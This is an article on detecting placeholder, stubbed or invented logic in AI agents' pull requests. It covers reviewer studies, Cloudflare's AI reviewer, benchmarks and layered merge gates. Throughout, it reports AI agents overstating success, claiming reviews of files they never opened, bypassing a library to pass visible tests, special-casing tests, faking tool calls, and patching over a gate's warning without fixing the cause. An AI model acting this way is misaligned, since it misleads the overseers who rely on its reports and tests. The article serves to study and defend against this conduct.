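The experiment shows that people can find functional failures that tests miss, but it doesn't show how many they overlook, because nobody checked the accepted patches for hidden faults. To measure that, researchers would have to plant placeholders in pull requests and count how many the reviewers find, and no such controlled experiment seems to exist.

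*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the closest study, by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions, some of them incorrect. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling a revision as written by a person or an AI had no statistically supported effect, so marking pull requests as AI-written may do little by itself.

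### Why fluent code is hard to judge

Reviewers rarely have time to check every line, so they also look for signs that the author understood the problem. Clear names, a helpful docstring and sensible handling of unusual cases used to be decent signs because they took some effort. The invented formula, for example, charges extra for islands. A person who wrote that line would probably have seen the carrier's price list, but a language model can write it just as easily without seeing the list.

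A reviewer also learns less from a model's past work than from a human author's, since the model may solve one task properly and invent the answer to the next. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 developers and other practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. While 78% said the author's track record influenced their initial trust in human-written code, only 32% said they considered the reputation of the AI tool.

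The respondents answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests, and 65% reported less initial trust in the AI-written ones. They also said that they would review them differently:

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often convinces me | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| My own reasoning through the critical cases is what most often convinces me | 28.5% | 55.2% |
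| I block the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| I run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| I rewrite some of the logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

These answers fit the problem of substituted code quite well, because reviewers still use the tests to investigate but fewer accept them as sufficient proof. When respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they take, understanding the intent from the pull request's description fell from an average rank of 3.0 to 4.0. Spending less time on a description that an agent wrote makes sense, but it could backfire if the reviewer doesn't read the original request.

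The survey relies on self-reports. Respondents always answered the question about human-written code first, which may have led them to exaggerate the contrast with AI-generated code. Their caution also seems inconsistent with the thousands of agent pull requests that projects merged without a comment, although the respondents and the people who merged those pull requests probably overlap very little.

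### Small changes and working demonstrations

Reviewers can partly offset the effect of fluent code by asking for smaller changes and for proof that the code works. In the survey, 58% said the size of an AI-written change affected their trust, compared with 45% for human-written changes. Singh and colleagues found that complexity led developers to accept more wrong code, which suggests that simpler changes would also help. The missing carrier call is much easier to notice in a pull request that contains only `shipping_quote` and its tests than in one with forty files. GitHub recommends asking for a smaller pull request if the diff touches more than five unrelated files or the reviewer can't state its purpose in one sentence.

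Because the invented formula is only two lines long, size alone won't expose it, but a demonstration the reviewer controls can. A screenshot of the checkout showing 7.90 euros proves little, because all five versions can produce it. The reviewer can choose a new parcel, look up its price on the carrier's website and ask to see the same price in the shop. This would expose every version except the silent fallback, unless an invented price happened to match. To check for the fallback, the reviewer should then ask to see the checkout again with the connection to the carrier switched off.

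## Review by language models and checks of the agent's report

A language model can check where a price comes from in every pull request, including the many that no person reads. Models already write most of the review comments on agents' pull requests. A model can also compare claims in the agent's completion report, such as "integrated the carrier's API", with the agent's logs.

### How Cloudflare's reviewers work

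Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, describes such a system in detail in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (April 2026). Its engineers first put a diff into a simple prompt and asked a model to find bugs. The model returned vague suggestions, reports of nonexistent syntax errors, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. An agent that follows such error-handling advice might turn the correct one-line `shipping_quote` into the silent fallback.

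The current system handles a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) roughly like this:

1. A program removes files such as minified code and generated files, and saves the rest of the diff as one patch file per changed file.
2. It assigns the change to one of three tiers, depending on its size and on whether any file path sounds related to security.
3. A coordinating model receives the merge request's description and comments, earlier findings, the locations of the patch files and the project's own review instructions.
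4. The coordinator starts up to seven specialised reviewers, for example for security, performance and code quality. They read the relevant patch files and can open or search the rest of the code.
5. Each reviewer labels its findings as critical, warning or suggestion.
6. The coordinator merges duplicates and drops speculation, nitpicks and false alarms. If it is unsure about a finding, it reads the source code. It then posts a single comment with a decision.

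Some filtering happens earlier, because the prompts also list what a reviewer should ignore. For instance, the security reviewer must not report risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the prompts. The system averages only 1.2 findings per review.

The decision follows fixed rules:

| Findings | Decision |
|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | approve |
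| Only suggestions, or some warnings with no risk to production | approve with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a risky pattern | withdraw the approval |
| Anything critical, or a risk to production | block the merge |

A finding is critical if the problem will cause an outage or an attacker can exploit it. The stub `signature_is_valid`, which accepts every payment notice, should therefore block a merge. The invented formula causes no outage and creates no vulnerability, so a reviewer that noticed it would probably issue a warning. A single warning in an otherwise clean change still leads to approval.

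In its first 30 days, Cloudflare's system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19. Engineers can force an approval by commenting "break glass", which they did 288 times, or on 0.6% of merge requests. This suggests the system rarely obstructed them, but the system was also biased toward approval. Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings were correct or how many defects the reviewers missed, and it says the system doesn't replace human review.

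### Adapting such a system to substitutions

A team copying this design to catch substitutions would need to change a few settings. A change of at most ten lines in at most 20 files gets only one general reviewer and a cheaper coordinator, unless it touches a security-related file. All five versions of `shipping_quote` are shorter than ten lines. Small pull requests help human reviewers, but in this design they can get a lighter review.

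The filter for generated files is another gap. It looks for markers such as `@generated` or `eslint-disable` near the top of a file. But `eslint-disable` is an ordinary comment for suppressing JavaScript linter warnings, and an agent might add it just for that purpose. By Cloudflare's description, the filter would then exclude the whole file from the review. The coordinator also treats a finding as resolved if the developer replies "won't fix", but only a person's reply should count if an agent wrote the change.

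The most important gap is the original request, which isn't among the inputs that Cloudflare lists. The coordinator sees the merge request's description, which the agent may have written. If it says "calculates shipping prices from weight and postcode", the invented formula matches it perfectly. The gate should therefore take the request directly from the issue or the user's prompt and give the reviewer instructions such as these:

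```text
Flag:
- values that the code makes up although the request names their source
- error handlers that return substitute data without reporting the error
- requested effects for which you find no code

Do not flag:
- fakes used only by tests
- constants given in the request or in an older document
```

Reimann, in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, describes how the company introduces rules that can block merges. Its standards contain SHOULD and MUST statements. After a standard is approved, the AI reviewer only comments on violations. Once the standard is marked "enforced", the reviewer can withhold approval or block the merge when a change violates a MUST. The reviewer has flagged close to 230,000 violations this year and withheld approval for almost 16,000 of them, or about 7%. A rule against placeholder, hardcoded or mock code could start in the same comment-only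 stage while the team counts false alarms.

Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* describes a more cautious setup, in which findings neither approve nor block a pull request and a code owner still has to approve it. But the tool publishes the number of findings at each severity, so a team can use those counts to build its own merge gate.

### How many defects model reviewers find

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took bug reports from SWE-bench, traced the faulty lines to the pull requests that had introduced them, and asked AI systems to review those pull requests. The benchmark contains 584 cases, but the published results cover 174 from the human-screened SWE-bench Verified.

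Four models reviewed the changes both in a single attempt and with extra rounds in which each model criticised and revised its own review. The extra rounds helped all four. The best systems, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 with these rounds, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the known bugs, and 48.8% and 45.8% of the high-severity ones.

Useful comments don't show that a reviewer catches most bugs. Judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Likewise, a reviewer of the invented formula could sensibly suggest named constants and a check for negative weights without mentioning the missing carrier. Pereira and colleagues advise teams to use such agents to assist human reviewers, not to gate merges.

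They also excluded bugs that a model considered impossible to infer from the code change. This filter might have excluded the invented formula, because only the request shows that the price should come from the carrier. A marked stub, however, would be easier to notice than a typical bug. The one-third figure could therefore be too high for some substitutions and too low for others.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) measures how many of the problems raised by human reviewers on real pull requests are also found by language models. The benchmark contains 350 pull requests, and eight models reviewed 100 of them. Given the diff and a short summary, the models found 21% to 31% of the problems according to the results table, though the abstract gives a minimum of 15%. Depending on the model, 19% to 42% of the comments were fabrications, meaning they got the facts wrong or referred to code the model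 hadn't seen.

All eight models scored worse when the prompt also contained surrounding code and outlines of the tests, so Kumar recommends giving them only the diff. This seems like bad advice for finding substitutions, because a reviewer of `shipping_quote` needs to be able to open `CarrierClient` when necessary. Opening a file doesn't require a longer prompt, whereas the experiment added a fixed bundle of text to a single prompt and didn't let the models look anything up. The tested models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are also no longer current.

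*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reviews lead to the right fix. Its benchmark, c-CRAB, turns a human reviewer's comment into a test that the original code fails. An AI tool reviews the code, a separate coding agent revises it using that review, and the test runs again. Four tools, including Claude Code and Codex, together solved only around 40% of the tasks.

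This is a stricter standard than noticing a problem. In one case, a database field allowed at most 200 characters. Claude Code pointed out the limit and suggested raising it, but the human reviewer had asked for a field with no limit, and the revised code failed the test. A vague review comment on the invented formula could fail in the same way. If the reviewer only asks for an explanation of the 0.60, the agent can add a code comment that calls it the rate per kilogram. The reviewer has to say that the price must come from the carrier.

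In *Autonomous Code Review*, Shakhabov (2026) ran hidden tests on patches before and after an AI review. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote patches for 12 GitHub issues, reviewed each other's patches, and could then revise their own. Of the 40 runs that finished, four passed the hidden tests before the review and 36 failed, and no result changed after it.

The experiment gave reviewers little chance to help. They had one turn and no tools, and for nine of the 12 issues the models saw only the title. All 30 finished runs on those nine issues failed. A reviewer who doesn't know what the user wanted can hardly notice that the change leaves it out. The tests recorded only pass or fail, so partial improvements would not show in the results.

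These four benchmarks measure defects in general. None reports how many placeholders, stubs or fake clients a reviewer would catch.

### Reading the code and running it

Many of these reviewers, like the judges in EvilGenie, could only read the code. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that reading code can reveal little. The benchmark has coding agents build, extend or improve other AI agents, then tests the results on hidden cases.

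In ten of the tasks, the agents started from an empty folder. A model scored the source code of every finished program without running it. With the weakest builder excluded, programs that scored zero on the hidden cases had an average code score of 44.2, compared with 45.8 for the others. Running the programs exposed much more, as 157 of the 270 recorded runs on hidden cases (58.1%) produced no valid result, nearly always because the program stopped with an error or ran out of time.

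Some failures were less obvious, so a reviewer that runs code also has to check the output. One agent extended OpenWiki, a program that writes documentation. Its version passed every validity check and reported that it had finished, but four of the five required kinds of output were empty in every hidden case.

A reviewer with access to a terminal can run the network-cut test on `shipping_quote`, while one that can only read the code has to work out where the price comes from. Running code also helps the reviewer check its own suspicions, so a team could require every finding that blocks a merge to include a command that reproduces the problem. TestJack, the auditing system described earlier, similarly writes a failing test for each suspected error.

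### Checking a report claim by claim

Suppose the agent delivers the invented formula with this report: "I integrated the carrier's API and added two tests. All tests pass, and customers now see live prices." The gate can split the report into separate claims and look for evidence of each:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| I added two tests | new tests in the diff | two tests |
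| All tests pass | a test run on this exact version | a successful run |
| I integrated the carrier's API | code that contacts the carrier, and a logged reply | neither |
| Customers see live prices | a run in which a different reply changes the price | no such run |

The two true claims make the report sound reliable, but neither is evidence about the carrier. It helps to decide what evidence a claim needs before searching for it, because afterwards almost any successful command can look like support.

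The evidence also has to come from the right version and show the full result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". The agent had run a health check, but on an older version. Another agent filtered a linter's output down to a line giving the number of files checked, then reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error.

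For this study, published in November, Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 claims into four categories, with some claims in more than one:

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", although some controls on the page were unchanged |
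| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | a report of 14 open tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | a suspected cause presented as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | a fix said to be in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed |

Among the overstated claims, 110 concerned incomplete work and 71 concerned conditions that the code didn't handle. Given the silent fallback, a claim that customers always see the carrier's price would belong to the second group. In another 56, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof that the whole thing worked, which is a clear risk when tests use mocks.

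The cases came from Tang and colleagues' study of real sessions between developers and coding agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study covered 20,574 sessions and that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misaligned behaviour it found.

In one of them, an agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. It tested the plugin in isolation, with a mock client in place of OpenCode's real services, and the plugin initialised in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. Someone who checked the report claim by claim would have looked for a log of OpenCode starting with the plugin and found only the mock test.

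### How often reports are wrong and how well a detector works

Yang and colleagues also examined 435 reports from randomly sampled sessions, because a collection of admitted errors can't show how common such errors are. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). These claims include wrong counts and faulty explanations, so the percentage isn't the share of reports that conceal a substitution. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so other users may see different rates.

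The researchers then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to extract a report's claims and compare them with the session record, with their four categories guiding the search. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether the report contained unfaithful claims.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 78.75% | 59.71% |
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% |

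The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but users had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch, while the simple question turned up nothing clearly wrong with the claim. FaithDetector also flagged some claims unnecessarily. One was that an installation command had created a file, which was flagged because nobody had looked at the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it.

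These are good results, but the researchers warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. The method also needs the commands the agent ran and their output. Pull requests often don't include these, so a team would have to save the session and attach it.

The records should come from continuous integration or another system that the agent can't edit. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

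A report can be accurate even when the agent has made a substitution. If the agent writes "the function calculates a price from the weight and postcode", that is true even though the formula is invented, so FaithDetector would have no false claim to flag. The gate should therefore also compare the report with the request and list every requested effect that the report doesn't claim. In this example, the report doesn't claim that the function contacts the carrier, which is enough reason to ask whether it does.

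Wang and colleagues also checked the coding agents' final reports. Six of 42 reports on newly built agents (14%) and three of 19 on improved ones (16%) said the work was complete when the records showed otherwise. These rates are lower than Yang's 37%, perhaps because they include only claims of completion. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted a partial failure, so it seems reasonable to send such an admission to a person without checking it first.

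### Reviews that skip files

An AI reviewer's report of "no problems found" can be just as unreliable as the coding agent's own report. Smyth and colleagues tested this with OverclaimBench, in which agents reviewed a collection of files containing planted defects. Three of the five scenarios were code reviews. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Of these reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything (52.8%) or didn't mention the unread files (27.5%). The percentage of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

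Agents that skipped files but claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the lines needed to recognise them, and 1.8% when they had not.

The researchers designed these scenarios to require thorough reading, so the rates may be lower for an ordinary pull request. But the check is simple enough to use anyway, because a script can compare the list of changed files with the reviewer's log without a model's judgment. If the reviewer never opened `shop/quotes.py`, an approval doesn't cover `shipping_quote`.

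This check is still needed when several reviewers split the work. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. More runs then covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model. A system like Cloudflare's, where each specialist reads only the files relevant to its task, should record for each file whether any specialist opened it.

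### When one model family writes and reviews

A model that reviews code written by a closely related model may miss the errors that model makes. For example, it may misread the request in the same way or accept an invented price as plausible. Some teams therefore choose a reviewing model from another company.

There is little evidence that using a reviewer from another company helps. In Otterson's mutation-testing experiment, a critic from another company did better, but a single repetition accounted for much of the gap. Shakhabov saw no change in hidden-test results with reviewers from the other company, but did not test same-company reviewers, so the experiment can't show which works better.

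In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored the source code. Its average scores of 44.2 and 45.8 barely distinguished useless programs from the rest, even though DeepSeek models, which belong to a different family, had written half of the programs. Wang and colleagues don't report these averages separately for each model family, so the judge may have done better on some families than on others.

Some evidence suggests that a model can also improve on its own first answer. The extra rounds in *CR-Bench-v2* raised every model's detection rate by 2.9 to 12.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the judge, though each model was correcting its own review, not its own code. FaithDetector's more structured procedure raised recall by about 27 points with the same model. A team that already uses one company's models might therefore gain more from giving those models better instructions, the original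 request and permission to run code than from adding a second vendor.

A human reviewer may add a more distinct perspective than another model would. Zhang and colleagues found that AI reviewers often commented on different aspects of a change than human reviewers did, which is a reason to use both.

No published experiment seems to have compared same-family and cross-family reviewers on substituted code. A team could run a small one by planting the five kinds of substitution in old pull requests and giving each pull request to two reviewers. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the substitutions. Both will miss only 4% of them if their mistakes are independent. If they miss the same ones, the second reviewer catches nothing new and the pair still misses 20%.

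## Combining the checks when placeholders look like real logic

The report check, the code reviewers and the tests cover different parts of a change, so a merge gate needs more than one of them. The table shows what each check, if it works as designed, should find in the five versions of `shipping_quote`.

| Check | Marked stub | Bare constant | Answer table | Invented formula | Silent fallback |
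|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two original price tests | caught | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| Comment search | caught | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Rules for constant returns and unused parameters | caught | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| Values shared with the tests | caught | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| Search for a path to the carrier | caught | caught | caught | caught | only if every returned price must use the carrier's reply |
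| Import barriers | missed | missed | missed | missed | only if the fake is in test code or has a banned name |
| Revert check on a new function | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Mutation of the function | only if the tool lists bodies that return one literal | only if the tool lists bodies that return one literal | only if someone asks about the untested default | only if someone asks about the untested island fee | only if someone asks about the untested handler |
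| Property: 30 kg costs more than 1 kg | caught | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| Property: the price equals a mock carrier's reply | caught | caught | caught | caught | only if the mock also raises an error |
| Hidden test of a 7 kg parcel | caught | caught | caught | caught | missed |
| Contract test of `CarrierClient` | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Test with the network cut | caught | caught | caught | caught | caught |
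| Random price from a local server | caught | caught | caught | caught | missed |
| Human or model reviewer | only if they read the comment | only if they know the request | only if they know the request | only if they know the request | only if they open the error handler |
| Agent's report compared with logs | only if it claims live prices | only if it claims live prices | only if it claims live prices | only if it claims live prices | only if it claims to handle failed calls correctly |

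A search for placeholder comments misses a placeholder once its comment is deleted. Rules that flag constants and unused parameters miss code that computes something from its inputs. If the agent could read the tests, code that looks up the expected answers in a hardcoded table can pass them. An invented formula can pass every automatic check that uses only the diff and the visible tests.

Five checks catch the formula outright. The hidden test contains a price from the carrier, and three others test whether the result changes when the carrier's reply changes or is missing. The fifth, the path search, is a structural rule, but it works only because somebody took the carrier's name from the request and gave it to the tool.

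The network-cut test catches all five versions, but it isn't enough by itself because it passes code that calls the carrier and ignores the reply. It also can't detect a placeholder in a function that calculates a discount without using an outside service.

A user's post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Coding behavioral anti-patterns observed from composer2.5 implementation work*, suggests a question for choosing checks: "whether the evidence could remain green while the claim is false". The post is one person's account, but the question is useful here because every test of `CarrierClient` could pass even if `shipping_quote` never uses the client.

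### Why a fourth check may add nothing

Suppose a team has three checks that each miss 40% of substitutions. If their misses are independent, only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of substitutions get past all three. But if 40 of every 100 substitutions are invented formulas, and each check misses those and catches everything else, all three miss the same 40. A fourth check of the same kind would miss them too.

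In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) calculates the limit on a series of checks that all miss some of the same substitutions. If 2% of changed functions are substitutions and every check misses the same 40% of them, adding checks can reduce the share among merged functions to about 0.8%, but no lower. Han's formula assumes that the checks never reject correct code. In practice, false alarms keep accumulating as checks are added, even after detection stops improving. Four blocking checks with independent 5% false-positive rates would stop about 19% of correct functions.

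Most real checks are somewhere between these extremes. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give each fault *i* its own probability of escaping a check, θ(*i*). The chance that two checks A and B both miss a randomly chosen fault is then

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

E stands for the average over all faults. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two checks tend to miss the same faults and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. For example, a reviewer might miss 10% of the easy substitutions and 70% of the hard ones, which averages to 40% if there are equal numbers of each. If a second reviewer has the same strengths and weaknesses, both will miss 25% of the substitutions, compared with 16% if their misses were independent. If the second reviewer has the opposite strengths,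 both will miss 7%.

Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. The analysis used results from 27 people who read the code and 36 who tested it. In the second program, testers missed one fault 94% of the time, while code readers missed it 15% of the time. For another fault, the rates were 28% for testers and 81% for code readers.

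| Checks applied | Faults missed, program 1 | Faults missed, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readings | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Pairing one of each method did best in both programs, and in the second it did better than predicted for independent checks. The model calculated these combined rates from the individual results, and nobody tested actual pairs. The faults came from railway signalling rather than AI-written stubs, but the reason for mixing methods applies to both.

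### Several models are fewer than they seem

A panel of language models is a tempting way to add checks, because a team can buy another reviewer for a dollar or so. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one piece of text relates to another. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

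independent judges. The correlation on the main dataset was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independence would predict fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss, with ten open-weight judges worth 3.51 independent ones. Neither experiment involved code review, so the exact numbers won't carry over.

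*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) used tasks closer to a merge gate. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of work (code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%.

The different model may simply have been a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, and a cheap outside model was no better than the same-model reviewer. Song worked alone and had to exclude some records of uncertain origin. A second model family seems worth trying, but it is safer to follow Han's broader advice that a new source of evidence, such as running the program, helps more than another opinion about the same text.

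For `shipping_quote`, a comment search, a constant-return rule and a model reading the diff all rely on what the agent wrote. A team choosing only three automatic checks would do better to keep the constant-return rule and replace the other two with a test against a carrier price hidden from the agent and a test run with the network disconnected.

### A gate in order of cost

Cheap checks should run first, because they can stop some changes before the gate spends money on the expensive ones. A sensible order looks like this:

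| Stage | When it runs | What a finding does |
|---|---|---|
| Comment search and structure rules | every change | warns |
| Import barriers | every build | blocks |
| Revert check and mutation | changed functions that have tests | warns, but blocks a bug fix if its new test passes on the old code |
| Properties | changed functions that only compute a result | blocks if a person approved the property, otherwise warns |
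| Hidden and live tests | the request, the old code or the new code involves an outside service | blocks |
| Model review with the original request | changes that passed the earlier stages | warns, unless a command reproduces the problem |
| Human reading | payments, logins, personal data and unresolved warnings | the reviewer decides |

The request needs to name outside services in a machine-readable form, so that the gate can determine which path to search for and which live tests to run. A field in the issue template would be enough.

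A finding should block a merge when anyone can reproduce it and it has only one plausible meaning. Production code that imports `FakeCarrierClient` meets this standard, and so does a price that doesn't change when the carrier's reply changes. The line `return 7.90` doesn't meet it, because 7.90 might be a flat rate. The standard can be lower for payments and other sensitive code.

*Catching the shortcuts AI coding agents take to look done* describes Kinnard's tool, Swarm Orchestrator, which looks for weakened tests, swallowed errors and similar problems. By his own count, it found 253 of 300 defects he had planted in real pull requests. He still makes its findings advisory by default because structural checks raise too many false alarms. An optional mode that runs the code averages about 3.4 findings per clean pull request, and he considers none of its signals reliable enough yet to reject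 a change automatically.

Those runtime checks, such as mutation testing, flag anything suspicious. The shop's live tests compare results with the correct answer stated in the request, so they should cause far fewer false alarms.

### One pull request through the gate

Suppose an agent submits eight new functions, including `shipping_quote` with the invented formula and `parcel_weight`, which adds up the weights in a basket. The issue names the carrier. The times below are illustrative and assume one test run takes 12 seconds.

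| Step | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, constants and unused parameters | 5 s | nothing found |
| Path to the carrier | 10 s | warning: `shipping_quote` can't reach it |
| Build with import barriers | 40 s | passes |
| Revert check | 0 s | skipped, because the functions are new |
| Two constant-body mutants per function | 192 s | the tests kill all 16 |
| Property: adding an item never lowers the weight | 20 s | passes |
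| Network cut and random price | 30 s | both tests fail, merge blocked |

The gate takes just under five minutes and stops the change before a model or a person has to review it. Mutation testing takes almost two-thirds of that time and finds nothing, because no constant can match both recorded prices. It would have been more useful if the agent had written only a weak test. If mutation testing becomes slow, the team can run the 30-second live tests first.

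If the issue had not named the carrier, the gate would have had no path to search for and would not have run the live tests. All the remaining steps would have passed, and the reviewers would have had to catch the invented formula themselves.

### When the agent repairs the flag

The gate must then report the failure, and in many setups it reports to the agent first. *YUL* (2026), a paper on the security of third-party software that agents install, explains how to do this with *hooks*, which are commands that run at fixed points in an agent's work. If a hook blocks an action, the model receives the hook's message in place of the action's result and can try again. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), hooks in the coding agent OpenHands can also prevent the agent from finishing, or require tests and linting.

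Suppose the gate's message is "`shipping_quote` can't reach the carrier". The agent could return the carrier's price, or it could keep the invented formula and add a call to the carrier whose reply it ignores. With the ignored call, the path search and the network-cut test would both pass, and only the random-price test would still fail. If the gate ran only the first two checks, its message would have helped the agent get an invented price merged.

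The Cursor forum post calls this kind of repair "symptom-only correction". Deleting a TODO and renaming a fake class are other examples. The agent can do this without intending to deceive, because a message that names a line and a rule can lead it to change that line until the rule no longer applies.

The linter loop that Blyth and colleagues ran on GPT-4o also cut security issues from over 40% to 13% and readability violations from over 80% to 11%, but these figures don't measure missing behaviour either. A warning can also disappear for a legitimate reason while the code stays the same. *CodeCureAgent* fixes the code if it classifies a warning as correct and suppresses the warning if it doesn't.

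### An experiment with visible test results

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) ran the most relevant experiment in *Building to the Test*. They asked a coding agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library in another web framework. A set of 222 browser tests checked the table's behaviour through a demo application.

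In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, it could run them without limit but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. The researchers then checked whether the demo used the library for sorting, selecting rows, resizing columns and moving around the grid.

| | No access to the tests | Access, and the agent ran them |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6 | 11 |
| Tests passed, of 222 | 148 to 189 | 221 or 222 |
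| Runs in which the demo bypassed the library for at least one feature | 0 | 7 |

In the remaining run, the agent had access but never ran the suite. It delivered a real library that passed 161 tests.

In the seven problem runs, the agent put some of the tested behaviour into the demo. The corresponding library code was missing or unused, so another program couldn't reuse that behaviour. In one run, the agent wrote a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, but still reported that it had implemented the requested parts.

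The researchers confirmed that the code was unused with a method close to extreme mutation. They emptied the library's method for resizing columns and reran the tests. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one run where the demo bypassed the library, while 12 of the 29 failed in a run where the demo used it.

Half of the runs with test access included an instruction to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Claude used its library properly in all three of those runs. GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in both of the runs where it used the tests. The experiment shows that hiding the test code isn't enough if the agent can keep submitting until every test passes, but 18 runs on one task are too few to tell how common such bypassing is.

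### The case for showing some results

The same experiment shows a drawback of hiding the results. Agents that couldn't see them wrote their libraries without cheating, but the libraries lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours, partly because the agents' own unit tests never ran the table in a browser.

Weaker models seem to need feedback most. In *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026), GPT-5.4 completed 13 of 15 attempts without feedback and all 15 with pass-or-fail results from continuous integration. A smaller model completed 4 of 15 without feedback, 8 with pass-or-fail results and 10 with full details. A model with 2 billion parameters failed every attempt, with or without feedback.

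*ImpossibleBench* (2025) compared three levels of access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Read-only access restored their performance on those tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but it didn't stop special-casing, the technique behind the answer table.

A team can avoid some of this trade-off by showing tests of old behaviour and hiding tests of the new request. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) always hid the tests for a new request. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher when they could see the tests for earlier requests. Those tests protected existing behaviour and showed the agents the project's names and conventions. In the shop, the agent could see all the checkout tests while the carrier's Hamburg price stayed hidden.

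Feedback from a new test can also lead to a genuine repair if the agent can't change the test. *ExecCritic* (2026) has a model write a test before repair begins and accepts the test only if it fails on the old code. In one case from the web framework Django, the test showed that the first patch mishandled an empty list, and the agent corrected the condition. As with the revert check, the test's expected result could still be wrong.

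### What to keep out of the agent's view

The agent should see the results of the build, import barriers and existing tests. A description of the missing behaviour, such as "the customer must see the price that the carrier returns", is better feedback than a rule number. The gate should not reveal the hidden prices or the exact inputs to the agent.

Some tests work almost as well when the agent can read them. The random-price test is one, because it chooses a new number on every run. Checks that observe a running program may also be harder to game in general. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* describes how models in training learned to write longer and longer web code because that raised their scores from judges that looked at code and screenshots. A judge that clicked through the running page didn't reward the extra length.

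A team can also quickly run out of hidden tests. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), which describes a way to build AI agents from written specifications, hides 30% to 60% of the tests during development, including boundary cases and variants of the visible examples. In production use, a hidden test that fails becomes visible so that the system can learn from it. A team that does this has to keep writing new hidden tests.

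The gate should also run every check itself. *AgentLens* (2026) found unverifiable or overstated claims about testing in 13 of 32 reviews of agents' work, including claims of success after the work had failed the project's formatting or build rules.

To avoid endless retries, the team could allow the agent two attempts at a failed check and then send the change and its earlier versions to a person.
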